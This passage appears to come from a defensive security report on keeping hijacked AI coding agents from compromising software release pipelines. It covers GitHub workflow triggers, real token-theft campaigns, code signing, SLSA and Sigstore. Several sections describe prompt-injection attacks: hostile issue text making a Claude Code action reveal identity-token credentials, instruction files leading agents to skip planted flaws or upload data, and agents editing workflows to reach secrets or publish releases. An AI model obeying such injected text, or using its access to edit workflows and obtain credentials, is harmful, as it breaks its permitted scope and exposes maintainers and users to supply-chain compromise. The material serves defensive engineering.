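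An early version also let the agent reuse approvals, and it blocked only 77.8% of these replay attempts. Making each approval single-use raised the figure to 100%. This restriction depends on a reliable record of which approvals the agent has already used. When eight programs wrote to Jing's record at the same time, it lost 31.32% of the entries until he added a lock. On a busy project, a missing entry could make a used approval look unused.

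The full system refused 6 of the 54 normal tasks, or 11.1%. The policy program had allowed all six, but the sandbox permitted writing in fewer places than the policy did. Owners could avoid some of these refusals by making the two sets of limits match.

Jing also tested whether an instruction could replace the approval system. He told Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then gave each model 150 cases five times. Across the three models, 78.1% of the dangerous operations and 94.7% of the disguised ones counted as permitted.

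In those figures, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that the agent would grant its own request, as might happen if no person were present. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% for permitting dangerous operations, although it asked for confirmation in 32.7% of all its answers. Fewer attacks would succeed if an attentive person answered the requests. Jing made the same assumption for his own system, which makes the comparison fairer, although the models were tested on a smaller sample of cases.

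The 7.7% comes partly from a model of how the sandbox would behave. When Jing ran suitable attacks in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but the model had not predicted any of those five successes. One deleted a file on another drive, which the sandbox should have prevented. All the tests ran on one Windows computer.

Jing also left supply-chain compromise out of scope, which matters greatly for merging. His system can guarantee that a script is the one a person approved, but if that script installs a malicious package, the approval covers that too. Most of the cases are commands with recognisable effects, such as deleting a protected file, so the results do not extend to patches with hidden flaws.

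### What a reviewer can catch

Hashes and single-use approvals preserve a reviewer's decision but don't improve it. If the attacker puts a backdoor in commit A and the maintainer misses it, every control described so far will help ensure that the backdoor is merged unchanged.

The 2026 evidence on how often a reviewer would miss it is indirect. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, Claude found one planted security flaw when no hostile instruction file was present. When Jing gave models the same case five times, at the setting meant to minimise random variation, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. Those cases were commands, not patches, but if patch reviews vary as much, an attacker could resubmit a rejected change until one run approved it.

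Automated review has known gaps. GitHub says that Copilot does not review dependency files such as `package.json`, where a single line can bring in a malicious package. Copilot also reads its instructions from the branch under review, the same weakness that Isbarov and colleagues exploited in other agents. GitHub warns that Copilot may miss problems and advises owners to add a human review.

People have trouble with a different part of the task, which is knowing what else a subtle change affects. Hossen's work suggests how hard this is even without an attacker. He used a script and his own reading to draw up 30 candidate lists of the files behind an approved file. When he audited them, only 8 needed no correction, and he abandoned 7 because he could not complete them. A maintainer reading a pull request usually sees only the changed lines and has much less time.

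Reading can also miss faults that appear as soon as someone runs the code. Jing found four defects in his own system through testing and none through design review. One made the system refuse too much, which looked like good security in the overall results. Nobody had deliberately hidden these defects, whereas an attacker would try to hide theirs.

None of these results measures how often people or models catch deliberately hidden flaws. Owners therefore can't calculate how much risk a required review removes, or how much more a second review would remove. They can make the reviewer's task easier by asking agents for small patches that touch few files, and they can require specialists to review the code where a hidden flaw would do the most damage.

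Teams that let Copilot approve anything should start with paths where a mistake would do little harm, perhaps documentation. But a rule that covers all Markdown files would also cover `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, so Copilot could approve changes to the instructions that later agents will follow.

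## Changing the pipeline's own files

An edited workflow file can take effect as soon as an agent pushes it, whereas a backdoor in a project's source code does no harm until someone builds or runs it. The workflow file also sets the permissions of the job it starts, so an agent that can change workflow files may be able to merge, sign and deploy, even if its owners never meant to give it those powers.

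### How one edit yields the other privileges

Suppose the agent fixing the date-parsing bug works on a branch of the project's own repository, and a hostile comment leads it to add a workflow that runs on every push. The new file can give the attacker several things:

- The project's secrets. Wiz notes that an added workflow can read any repository, organisation or environment secret that it references. With a registry key, the attacker can publish a release from any computer, and with a signing key they can sign it.
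- An identity token, which the job can exchange for a session with the cloud provider that runs the live service.
- A job token that can write to the repository. The job can use it to push code to unprotected branches, or to report that a required check has passed.

Owners can limit this with settings that the workflow file doesn't control. A deployment environment can withhold its secrets until a reviewer approves, and a cloud provider can check which branch an identity token came from before accepting it.

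Attackers have used this route for at least a year. *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), from the Python Package Index (PyPI), describes attackers who edited workflows in many repositories to send publishing tokens to outside servers. They obtained some tokens but do not appear to have used them on PyPI, and PyPI cancelled the tokens. Wiz reports that attackers in the GhostAction campaign of September 2025 added a workflow to 817 repositories and took 3,325 secrets.

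### Which edits take effect before a merge

The event that starts a GitHub workflow determines whether an unmerged edit to the workflow file runs. For some events, GitHub uses the file from the proposed change, and for others it uses the copy on the default branch.

| Event | Workflow file that runs | Unmerged edit takes effect? | Credentials available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | The one in the pushed commit | Yes | The repository's secrets |
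| `pull_request`, from a branch of the same repository | The one in a trial merge of the change | Yes | The repository's secrets |
| `pull_request`, from a fork | The one in a trial merge of the change | Yes | Read-only token by default, no stored secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | The default branch's | No | The repository's secrets and token |
| `workflow_run` (starts after another workflow) | The default branch's | No | Secrets and a token that can write |
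| New issue or comment | The default branch's | No | The repository's secrets |

GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* explains that, for an open pull request without conflicts, GitHub creates a temporary commit combining the change with its target branch and runs `pull_request` workflows on that commit. A stranger who edits a workflow in a fork can therefore change what runs, but GitHub restricts runs from forks, so there is little worth stealing. Those restrictions do not apply to a coding agent that pushes to a branch of the same repository, so a workflow it edits may run with the project's secrets.

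With `pull_request_target`, a stranger who opens a pull request cannot change the workflow file, so GitHub lets the run use the project's credentials. Until December 2025, GitHub took the file from whichever branch the pull request targeted, so an attacker could target an old branch and run a vulnerable workflow that the owners had already fixed on the default branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that these runs would always take the workflow file from the default branch.

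The same update changed how GitHub applies an environment's branch rules. A `pull_request` run now counts as coming from the trial merge, and a `pull_request_target` run counts as coming from the default branch. Restricting the "production" environment to the default branch keeps its secrets away from an agent's branch, but a `pull_request_target` workflow that names this environment still meets the rule. The owners have to add a required reviewer to stop it.

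An attacker can steal a repository's secrets with a workflow edit that is never merged. In a campaign that Wiz calls Gheist, the attacker used stolen tokens to create more than 13,500 branches, each with a workflow that printed the repository's secrets into its own log. In private repositories these workflows ran to completion without approval, according to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026). The organisations' existing workflows also ran on the new branches and obtained AWS roles, so AWS must have accepted identity tokens from branches that nobody had reviewed. The attacker collected the secrets through GitHub itself, so there was no outside connection for a firewall to block.

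### What stolen write access yielded in wfx-loot

In November 2026 the security company Aikido reported a larger campaign, which it named wfx-loot. The attacker used stolen GitHub credentials, not a coding agent. According to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*, StepSecurity found that GitHub had issued some of these credentials to the hosting company Fly.io's app. A hijacked agent with the same write access could make the same edits.

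Aikido counted 4,837 compromised accounts that the attacker had used to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories, to find out where each account could write. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that 10,431 of these pull requests went to repositories the account did not own but could access as a collaborator or organisation member. One stolen token therefore exposed every project its owner could write to. The attacker then added a script that steals credentials, which ran in more than 1,800 repositories. Aikido later counted about 1,970 confirmed runs. These figures cover only what was publicly visible, and the attacker usually reverted the edit and deleted the run's logs within a minute.

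The script took secrets and cloud credentials from the runner and created long-lived AWS keys. It reported false passing checks to get past branch protection. In some projects, automated publishing released the attacker's change in a new version of a PHP package or a Go module, although Go builds never run the workflow file that contained the change.

Cancelling the stolen tokens did not always end the attacker's access. The script changed an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, and it set up Azure applications to accept sign-ins from workflows in the compromised repository. Owners have to find and remove these changes in their cloud accounts. A hijacked agent's edit to a workflow could have the same lasting effect, so once the workflow has run, reverting the commit is not enough.

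### Permissions and owners for workflow files

On GitHub, a personal token or an app needs a separate permission to create or change workflow files. The token GitHub creates for each job cannot have this permission, so an agent that holds only that token can propose a source change but cannot push an edited workflow. This is probably the simplest protection for a coding agent, and it works on every branch. It fails when owners give the agent a maintainer's personal token that includes the permission, and it doesn't cover files outside the workflow directory.

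A code owner for the workflow directory must approve any edit before it reaches a protected branch. This protects workflows triggered by an issue, a comment or `pull_request_target`, because they always run the default branch's copy. It doesn't stop an edited workflow from running on a push to the agent's own branch, because the run starts before anyone asks the code owner to approve the edit. StepSecurity, which sells a product for blocking such runs, describes four campaigns that ended in a workflow edit and argues that branch protection and code review repeatedly fail to catch these edits.

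In its March security roadmap, GitHub (2026) proposed a more direct remedy. Owners could bind secrets to a particular workflow, branch or environment, so that a modified or unexpected workflow would not receive them. GitHub planned a public preview within three to six months. It also planned to stop giving everyone with write access the power to manage secrets.

### Approval before a workflow runs

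A person can also approve the pipeline run itself. By default, GitHub waits for this approval before running the pipeline on its cloud agent's changes. If an agent's workflow opens a pull request with the job's token, the checks wait until someone with write access approves them, according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*. But according to GitHub's FAQ for Agentic Workflows, these pull requests don't start any checks.

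Owners can remove the wait by giving the workflow a personal or app token. In the same FAQ, GitHub recommends doing this with a personal token that can read and write the repository's contents. A token with only that permission still cannot edit workflow files, but the checks then start automatically and run whatever tests and package scripts the agent has changed.

Manual approval does not cover every event either, since `pull_request_target` workflows start without it (The Hacker News, 2026). Cloud Posse, an infrastructure company that had long required a maintainer's approval before pull request workflows ran, warns in its *Security Update* that teams easily assume the rule covers this event too.

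In July, GitHub (2026) began holding runs that it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator approves them in a logged-in web session, so a stolen API token alone should not be enough to approve a run. The hold applies only to public repositories on github.com. In the Gheist attack, every public run that Wiz examined remained on hold, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. Yet the wfx-loot script ran in more than 1,800 public repositories over three months after the hold began. GitHub's announcement doesn't explain how it recognises a malicious run, so owners can't tell which edits the check would miss.

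Fixed rules are more predictable. Since June, GitHub (2026) has offered a public preview in which administrators list who may start workflows and which events may trigger them. They can forbid `pull_request_target` throughout an organisation, or let an agent write code without letting it start any workflow. An agent that can't start workflows gets no test results until someone else starts the tests. A rule about accounts also fails if an attacker has stolen a listed account.

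### Actions pinned to exact commits

The code a workflow runs can change without any edit to the workflow's file, because workflows usually call actions from other repositories. Many workflows refer to an action by a tag, a version name that the action's owner can move to different code. According to CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer*, an attacker who compromised trivy-action, a security scanner's action, moved 76 of its 77 release tags to malicious code. A workflow that referred to the action by the original commit's hash would have kept running the original code.

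Pinning leaves a gap when an action calls other actions, because the hash in the owners' workflow does not fix their versions. GitHub's roadmap proposes a section in the workflow file that would lock these nested actions too and stop the run if any hash did not match.

Workflows that pin actions to a commit also miss automatic security fixes. In June, GitHub (2026) released version 7 of its standard checkout action, which by default refuses to fetch a fork's code in a `pull_request_target` workflow. GitHub planned to add the same protection to older versions in July. Workflows that follow a major version tag would receive it automatically, but those pinned to a commit need an upgrade. Owners who pin actions therefore need a person or tool to propose new hashes and a person to review them. If an agent proposes the hashes, it needs permission to edit workflow files.

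### Workflow files that a compiler generates

Owners can also avoid writing the workflow file by hand. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, they write a Markdown file with settings at the top and instructions for the agent below. A compiler turns it into an ordinary workflow file, called the lock file, which GitHub Actions runs. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes what the compiler adds, including checks that block pull requests from forks unless the owners allow them. In strict mode, the compiler rejects settings that give the agent's job write permission and requires actions to be pinned to commits.

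This makes review easier because a reviewer can read a short list of settings, and the compiler applies the same protections each time. But the lock file is an ordinary file in the repository, so anyone who can edit workflows can change it directly. A project that relies on the compiler should run it again in a trusted environment and reject any lock file that differs from the result.

The lock file also leaves out the agent's instructions, which GitHub loads from the Markdown file when the workflow starts. Changes to the settings need a new compilation, but an edit to the instructions takes effect on the next run without changing the lock file. A rule that requires review only for lock files would not cover such an edit. Owners can also add custom jobs and direct write permissions, which bypass the checks on the agent's requests.

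Pinning can also fail during compilation. The compiler has to query GitHub to turn a tag into a commit hash, and a token with few permissions may not allow that. GitHub therefore tells owners to commit a file of earlier lookups for the compiler to reuse. Like the lock file, this file determines which code the pipeline runs, so it needs the same protection.

### Files that steer the pipeline without being workflow files

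A workflow file often contains little more than instructions to install dependencies, build the project and run the tests, with the details in other files. A package manifest can name a script that runs during installation, a build file lists the commands that produce the program, and test configuration can load code before the first test. Socket points out that the workflow file may come from a trusted branch while the scripts, manifests and tests it runs come from an attacker's fork.

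The wfx-loot attacker used both kinds of file. The security company SafeDep found 8,093 public repositories with malicious changes on their main branches, according to the Russian-language *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026). The attacker had added the malicious code to an existing workflow in 7,309 cases, and in 771 to a script that npm, the JavaScript package manager, runs when it installs a package. A rule protecting the workflow directory would have missed those 771, almost one in ten. The code in the npm scripts could also run on the computer of any developer who installed the package.

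GitHub's new checkout action blocks the most common way of fetching a fork's code into a privileged run, but a workflow can still fetch the code with git or GitHub's command-line tool. The action also doesn't block such checkouts in workflows triggered by a comment. Owners can turn the protection off, an option GitHub kept for projects that need it, for example to produce a test coverage report with packages from a private registry.

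Owners could extend their review rules to manifests, build files, test configuration and agent instruction files. For the date-parsing bug, the agent might correct the parser, add a test and update a dependency. A rule that covered tests and manifests would hold two of those three edits for review, and most useful fixes include a test. The rule would still be incomplete, because any file the pipeline executes can affect how the pipeline behaves, and an attacker could put hostile code in the parser, which the tests run.

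If a job has no credentials, the owners don't need to classify the files it loads. Tests on an agent's branch can run with a read-only token and no secrets, whichever files the agent has changed. If a later step needs write access, such as posting the results as a comment, the owners can put it in a `workflow_run` workflow, a use that GitHub (2020) suggested when it introduced the event. That workflow comes from the default branch and has its own credentials. It must treat the test job's output as input from an attacker and must not run any of it. Strict path rules are then necessary only for files that a credentialed job loads before anyone reviews them. For files that such a job loads after the merge, protection still depends on the reviewer.

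### Permissions in agent instruction files

Agent instruction files are harder to control than workflow files because they are plain prose. A workflow file can list permissions that GitHub enforces, but an instruction to contact a server may appear in an agent's instruction file without any declaration that a program could check.

In a June survey of 10,008 public repositories, Madatha (2026, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*) found that fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files declared any permission boundary, compared with 33% of GitHub Actions workflows. Madatha calls this result indicative only, because it depends on a fragile parser and just 31 true positives. The comparison is also uneven, since some formats, including Codex's AGENTS.md, have no syntax for declaring permissions. The low figure partly reflects what vendors support, so it doesn't show that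 developers were careless.

The survey has stronger evidence that projects copy these files from one another. After allowing for forks, 10.1% of the files were exact duplicates of a file in an independent repository, and 75.5% of the matching pairs crossed organisational boundaries. Developers also seldom revise the files, 58% of which had only one commit. A hostile line in a popular template could therefore spread to many projects and remain there. Madatha proposes, and has built, a system that records approved versions by their hashes and checks agents' permissions with ordinary code. In tests, it caught deliberately introduced violations, but Madatha has not yet measured its effect on developers' work.

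*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to test an instruction file that declares no permissions. In its running example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, but the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first.

1. A language model translates the instruction into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer tool and to connect to the server.
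2. The agent performs the task in a sandbox that grants all three.
3. It repeats the task from the same starting point three times, each time with one permission removed. The instruction file stays the same.
4. The project's functional tests check every result. If the renamed function passes both with and without a permission, the task did not need it, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

Before drawing a conclusion, Aletheia checks that removing the permission blocked access, since another permission may allow the same access. The functional tests must also be independent of the instruction file, or an attacker could define the upload as part of the task through that file.

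Aletheia flagged all 314 hostile files and 3 of 85 harmless ones, or 3.5%. The 95% Wilson interval for the false alarm rate is wide, from 1.2% to 9.9%, because there were so few harmless files. All the hostile files came from one collection and 80 of the harmless ones from another, so differences between the collections may have made the task easier. On average, a test took 44.35 seconds and cost $0.22 per file, which is cheap enough to run whenever a pull request changes an instruction file.

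The result applies only to the tested task. If the task were to rename a function, a legitimate instruction to upload release notes would look unnecessary, so owners would have to choose tasks that match how they use the agent. The method is also unlikely to catch an attack that needs no extra permission. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, the instruction that made Claude overlook a planted flaw needed no file, tool or connection, so it would involve no permission that Aletheia could remove.

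## Signing, publishing and deploying

After a maintainer merges the fix for the date-parsing bug, the project has to build a package, sign it and publish it. Signing and publishing need some of the most valuable credentials in the pipeline. The build runs a lot of code that nobody in the project wrote, because it installs the library's dependencies and executes their scripts. A separated release therefore never runs the build on a machine that holds those credentials.

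### A release that builds without keys

Suppose the project releases a new version of the library from the approved merge commit.

1. A build job checks out that commit by its hash, installs the dependencies, runs the tests and produces the package. It has a read-only token, no secrets and no permission to request an identity token. It uploads the package and its digest, which is the file's hash.
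2. A signer outside that job downloads the package and computes the digest again. It asks GitHub which repository, commit and workflow the run used, because a hijacked build job could lie about them. If the commit is on the default branch, the workflow is the project's release workflow and a maintainer has approved the release, it signs the digest.
3. A publishing job checks the signature, obtains a short-lived credential from the registry and uploads the file.
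4. If the software also runs as an online service, a deployment job checks the same signature and installs the same file on the servers.

Like OpenSSH's monitor, the signer returns a signature without revealing the key. A malicious dependency in the build job can still corrupt a release, which the signer will then sign, but the project can withdraw that release. A stolen key would do more damage because the thief could sign any number of files until users' computers stopped trusting the key.

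The later jobs must not run anything in the package. For example, npm can run scripts from the package manifest when it publishes from a source folder, so the publishing job should upload the finished archive instead.

Owners can also buy signing as a service from an outside company. SignPath, for example, stores the signing key on its own systems, where the build steps cannot reach it, and verifies information from the pipeline before it creates provenance. An agent that edits a workflow file cannot change the service's rules. But the project has to trust another company and cannot release while the service is down.

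### The Axios compromise and OpenAI's signing workflow

On 31 March 2026, attackers who had hijacked a developer's account published two infected versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library for web requests. Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group, according to *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026) from Axios, an unrelated news outlet.

One infected version of Axios, 1.14.1, ran in a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI uses to sign its macOS applications, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026). The workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex's command-line program and Atlas, and to OpenAI's notarisation credentials. Notarisation is Apple's automated check of software distributed outside its App Store, and macOS by default blocks downloaded applications that lack it. No coding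 agent was involved, but a hijacked agent in that workflow could have reached the same certificate and credentials.

OpenAI concluded that the malicious code probably did not steal the certificate, partly because of when the code ran relative to when the job received the certificate, but it treated the certificate as compromised anyway. The order of steps is weak protection, because an early step can leave a program running or alter a tool that a later step on the same machine uses.

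OpenAI traced the incident to a workflow that referred to an action by a floating tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age of a few days would probably have kept out a version published the same day, although it would also delay urgent security fixes. Fixing both settings would still have left the certificate in a job that runs other people's code. If OpenAI had built the applications in one job and signed them in another, the infected library could still have tampered with the applications but could not have reached the certificate.

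OpenAI replaced the certificate, published new builds, checked that every notarisation under the old credentials was its own, and found no misuse. Revoking the old certificate immediately would have disrupted users, because macOS may block new downloads and first launches of genuine applications signed with a revoked certificate. OpenAI therefore first worked with Apple to block new notarisations under the old certificate, so that macOS would by default refuse to open a newly signed fake. It scheduled the revocation for 8 May, about four weeks after its announcement, and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse.

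### What SLSA's build levels require

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering on its way from source to user. Version 1.2 came out in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). The build levels, listed in SLSA's *Build*, grade how far users can trust an artifact's provenance, the statement of which source and build process produced it.

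| Level | Requirement | What it protects against | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing | No record of the build |
| L1 | Provenance exists | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | Provenance is trivial to forge |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | A deliberate attack on the build may be easy |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds and keeps the provenance key from the build steps | Tampering during the build | Malicious source code or dependencies |

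*From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, a practitioner's talk, says that most teams mean L2 when they refer to "SLSA". L3 matches the separated release above because signing moves outside the job. The platform must generate or verify every field of the provenance except the names and digests of the output files, which the build steps may supply. This exception gives an attacker little, since the build steps already determine what the output contains.

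L3 also requires a fresh environment for every build, and no build may plant false entries in a cache that another build uses.

L3 protects the key that signs the provenance, but the project is responsible for its other secrets. Under SLSA, L3 ensures only that a well-intentioned build runs securely, and the platform isn't required to prevent an insecure one. A workflow like OpenAI's could therefore run on an L3 platform and still expose an Apple certificate to a malicious library.

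The level also does not cover the artifact's dependencies, so an L3 package can contain an L0 dependency. SLSA made the levels independent so that projects would not have to wait for everyone further up the supply chain. A separate track for dependencies is in development.

Provenance protects users only if some program compares it with what the project is supposed to produce. SLSA suggests that a registry could reject a package that did not come from the project's official repository, or that the user's package manager could refuse one from an untrusted builder.

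### Sigstore and trusted publishing

A long-lived signing key is valuable to a thief and, as OpenAI found, disruptive to replace. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, avoids both problems by using a new key for each signature:

1. The signing job creates a key pair and requests an identity token from GitHub.
2. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate that names the workflow and lasts about ten minutes.
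3. The job signs the digest, records the signature in a public log and discards the private key.
4. A user's tool checks the signature and the certificate, along with evidence that the job signed while the certificate was valid. It then compares the workflow named in the certificate with the one it expects.

Owners can watch the public log for signatures that their workflow should not have made. The comparison in the last step is essential because an attacker can get a valid Sigstore signature for a workflow in their own repository. A tool that checks only whether a signature is valid would accept the attacker's package.

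PyPI and npm's registry both offer trusted publishing, which uses identity tokens in the same way for uploads. A package's owners tell the registry which repository and workflow file may publish it, and they can name a deployment environment too. When the publishing job presents a matching identity token, the registry gives it a short-lived upload credential. If the owners also delete their old registry keys, the project has no stored key for an attacker to steal.

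Naming an environment is optional, but without one, an agent with permission to edit workflows could publish from its own branch. The registry checks the workflow's file name but not its branch, and a push runs the workflow file in the pushed commit, so the agent could change the release workflow on its branch and obtain a token that the registry accepts. If the registry also requires the "production" environment, and GitHub admits only the default branch to that environment, the agent's run cannot publish.

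### The permission to request an identity token

A job that can request an identity token effectively has every permission that an outside system grants in exchange for that token, although the job's own permission list does not show them. In the default workflow for Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, the job had read-only access to code, issues and pull requests, but it could also request an identity token. Anthropic's server exchanged that token for another one that could write to the repository's code, issues, pull requests and workflow files.

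*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes two ways for an outsider to get that write access. RyotaK, a researcher at the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported both to Anthropic in January 2026.

The first began with the action's check on who could start a run, which normally allowed only people with write access but also accepted every GitHub App without checking its permissions. Anyone can create an app, and an app can open an issue in any public repository. When the action ran automatically with a fixed prompt, no other check blocked outsiders. Injected text could then make the agent reveal the credentials for requesting an identity token, and the attacker could repeat the exchange from elsewhere. Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository, so an attacker could have altered the action that other projects download.

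The second way was to combine two workflows that each looked limited. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let any user start the agent and gave it a token that could edit issues. An attacker who obtained this token could change a maintainer's issue just before a second workflow read it. That workflow had permission to request an identity token and treated the altered text as the maintainer's own. Other projects had copied the example. In February, attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration at Cline, which led to stolen publishing tokens.

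Anthropic fixed the first flaw within four days by rejecting apps by default. In later rounds of fixes, it stopped publishing run summaries by default, made the action ignore text edited after the run is triggered, and removed credentials from the environment of programs that Claude Code starts. It rated the severity of the flaws 7.8 out of 10.

Others found gaps in these repairs. Microsoft reported that credentials were removed from shell commands but not from the agent's file-reading tool, which could still reach the model key. Anthropic fixed this in Claude Code 2.1.128. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a collaborator who could not write code or start Claude, but could change what Claude read in a run that a maintainer had already authorised. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 7.5. RyotaK had by then reported about 50 ways around Claude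 Code's permission system, and advises against letting people without write access start the action.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the action now runs by default only for human users with write access, though owners can configure exceptions. But its default login to GitHub still requires permission to request an identity token, so the job that reads untrusted text still has that permission. Owners can reduce the job's power by creating their own GitHub App with access only to contents, issues and pull requests, which excludes workflow files.

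Replacing stored keys with identity tokens can make it harder to keep an agent from publishing. Anthropic lets a workflow exchange its identity token for access to the model, so no model key has to be stored. The workflow then needs permission to request identity tokens, even if the owners supply their own GitHub token. This is reasonable if no registry, cloud account or other outside system would give the agent's workflow anything more valuable than model access in exchange for its token. The release should run in a separate workflow with its own environment, and only that workflow should be able to publish.

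### Who signed, what built it, and whether it is safe

A valid signature shows only that someone with the project's key, or a workflow with the expected identity, signed that exact file. Provenance adds the source and the build process, and it is only as reliable as the platform that generated it. Neither shows that the code is safe, although people often read a valid signature that way. A backdoor that the reviewer missed therefore reaches users with a valid signature and accurate provenance. The malicious packages published from the TanStack project in 2026 also had valid attestations.

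Adventures in Nodeland, a developer's blog, argues that provenance would have confirmed the infected Axios release as genuine, because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's authenticated session. That is true if the attacker could also start the project's release workflow, though the provenance would at least have pointed investigators to the malicious source. An attacker who controlled only the registry account could not have produced matching provenance, so a package manager that required it would have rejected the release.

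Independent rebuilding tests which process built the artifact. If a build is reproducible, the same inputs always produce an identical file, so a second organisation can build the approved commit on its own platform and compare digests. A mismatch may mean that someone tampered with one of the builds, even if the signature and provenance look correct. SLSA cites the SolarWinds attack as a compromise of the build platform. The attacker inserted malicious behaviour during each build, which an independent rebuild could have exposed.

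SLSA does not require rebuilding, because some builds are hard to reproduce and owners of closed source code may not want to share it. The rebuilders must be independent, because one attack can compromise them all if they run the same vulnerable pipeline software. A rebuild from the same malicious source or dependency produces the same malicious file, so matching digests do not show that the file is safe.

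### What "Verified" means on an agent's commit

Anyone can enter any name, email address and date in a commit, as ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* points out. A post on safnet (2025) describes imitating a commit by GitHub's Copilot agent in June 2025. The fake had no "Verified" mark, but the agent could not sign its genuine commits either, so accepting its work required turning off the repository's signed-commit rule.

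GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has signed all its commits since April 2026, so it can now work in repositories that require signed commits (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*, 2026). Its commits name Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author. They also link to the agent's session log (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026).

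GitHub's *About commit signature verification* states that a bot's commit counts as verified if its signature is valid and the bot made the request under its own identity, without custom author details. On a Copilot commit, the verified mark therefore means that GitHub's agent made the commit and nobody has altered it since. The mark does not show that the human co-author has read the code, or that the agent was following its owners' instructions, since a hijacked agent's commits get the same mark.

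The mark still helps decide who must review a change, because it separates an agent's real commits from imitations. A draft of SLSA's threat list requires two people to review every change, including those from robots. It also tells owners to track who can control a bot with review or write permissions, since that person could use the bot to approve their own changes.

Anthropic's action can sign commits with an SSH key that the owners supply. It writes the key to the runner's disk and deletes it afterwards. A hijacked agent that reads the key can use it to sign commits elsewhere after the job ends. If it is a maintainer's personal key, those commits may appear to be the maintainer's. Signing through the platform keeps the key out of the agent's reach.

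Revoking a stolen key does not remove the "Verified" mark from commits already signed with it. GitHub checks the signature when someone pushes the commit, stores the result and does not check again. Investigators can use the recorded verification time to find commits verified after the theft. A commit can lose its mark for harmless reasons, such as GitHub's "rebase and merge" option, which creates new commits without signatures.

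### Approval, staged release and rollback

A required approval on a deployment environment stops a release that nobody intended, such as one started by a hijacked agent. It does much less against a bad artifact that has passed every earlier check, because the approver also sees passing tests and a valid signature. The deployment job can check the artifact's digest, so the approver's time is better spent checking whether the release is expected and what it changes.

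A staged release limits the harm from such an artifact by giving it to a small share of users first. Suppose an online service handles 100,000 sessions a day and sends 1% of them to the new version on the first day. A flaw then affects 1,000 sessions instead of 100,000. If it causes a visible error in one in 500 sessions, the chance of seeing at least one error that day is 1 − (499/500)^1,000, or about 86%. But a backdoor that causes no errors, or activates only after the release reaches everyone, will pass this stage.

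Each stage of a rollout also needs its own credentials. If the first server to receive the new version can read every customer's data, an attacker who controls that server can read it all, so limiting the server to 1% of the traffic protects very little. Giving each group of servers access only to its own users' data limits the damage, though many services share one database.

Rollback replaces the bad version with an earlier one. It is quick if the project has kept the earlier artifact and its digest, but it cannot recover stolen data or undo changes to a database. It also leaves in place any access the attacker has set up elsewhere, such as the altered cloud roles in the wfx-loot campaign. Old versions may contain known security flaws, so unrestricted power to roll back is dangerous. An agent that monitors the service could be allowed to request a return to one of the last three approved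 releases, and a program can check that request against a list.

A published package is harder to withdraw than a version running on the project's own servers. The owners can direct new installations to an older version, but computers that have already installed the bad one keep it. With npm, owners can first publish a version under a separate tag, so only people who ask for it receive it. Users can also delay installing new versions by setting a minimum package age, the setting missing from OpenAI's workflow. The delay helps only if someone examines new packages during the wait, as security companies now do.

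## Attacks that crossed the split through shared caches and credentials

A project can keep its publishing keys away from every job that reads untrusted text and still lose them if those jobs share storage with the jobs that hold the keys. In three cases from 2026, the job an attacker could reach first held no publishing credential but could write to a build cache that a more privileged workflow later restored. An attacker used this path to publish malicious packages from TanStack, and someone probably used it against the coding agent Cline. For OpenAI's Codex, researchers described the path but did not show that all of it worked.

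### Two lists

In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published the rule behind a simple test for such paths in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. Military security models of the time aimed to keep secrets from people without clearance. Biba reversed the direction of their rules to protect data from corruption. His model gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. Under the strict version, a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write data of higher integrity, so nothing an untrusted program writes can influence a trusted one.

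Applied literally, this would forbid the hand-over, because the privileged side has to read what the agent produces. A workable test allows exceptions but makes the owners name each one:

1. List everything the reading side can write. Call this W. It includes whatever the agent could write with a credential it might find on its machine.
2. List everything the privileged side later reads, including files that its tools load automatically. Call this R.
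3. For every item on both lists (W ∩ R), either remove it from one of them or have the privileged side verify it before use.

The date-parsing library has an agent that sorts bug reports and a separate release workflow. The agent's job can write labels, a comment and files on its own runner. Until GitHub changed the rules in June 2026, it could also write to the default branch's build cache. The release workflow reads the source on the default branch, the build cache and packages from the registry. The cache was the only thing the agent's job could write that the release also read. If applying a certain label started the release, the agent's job could affect the release through labels too.

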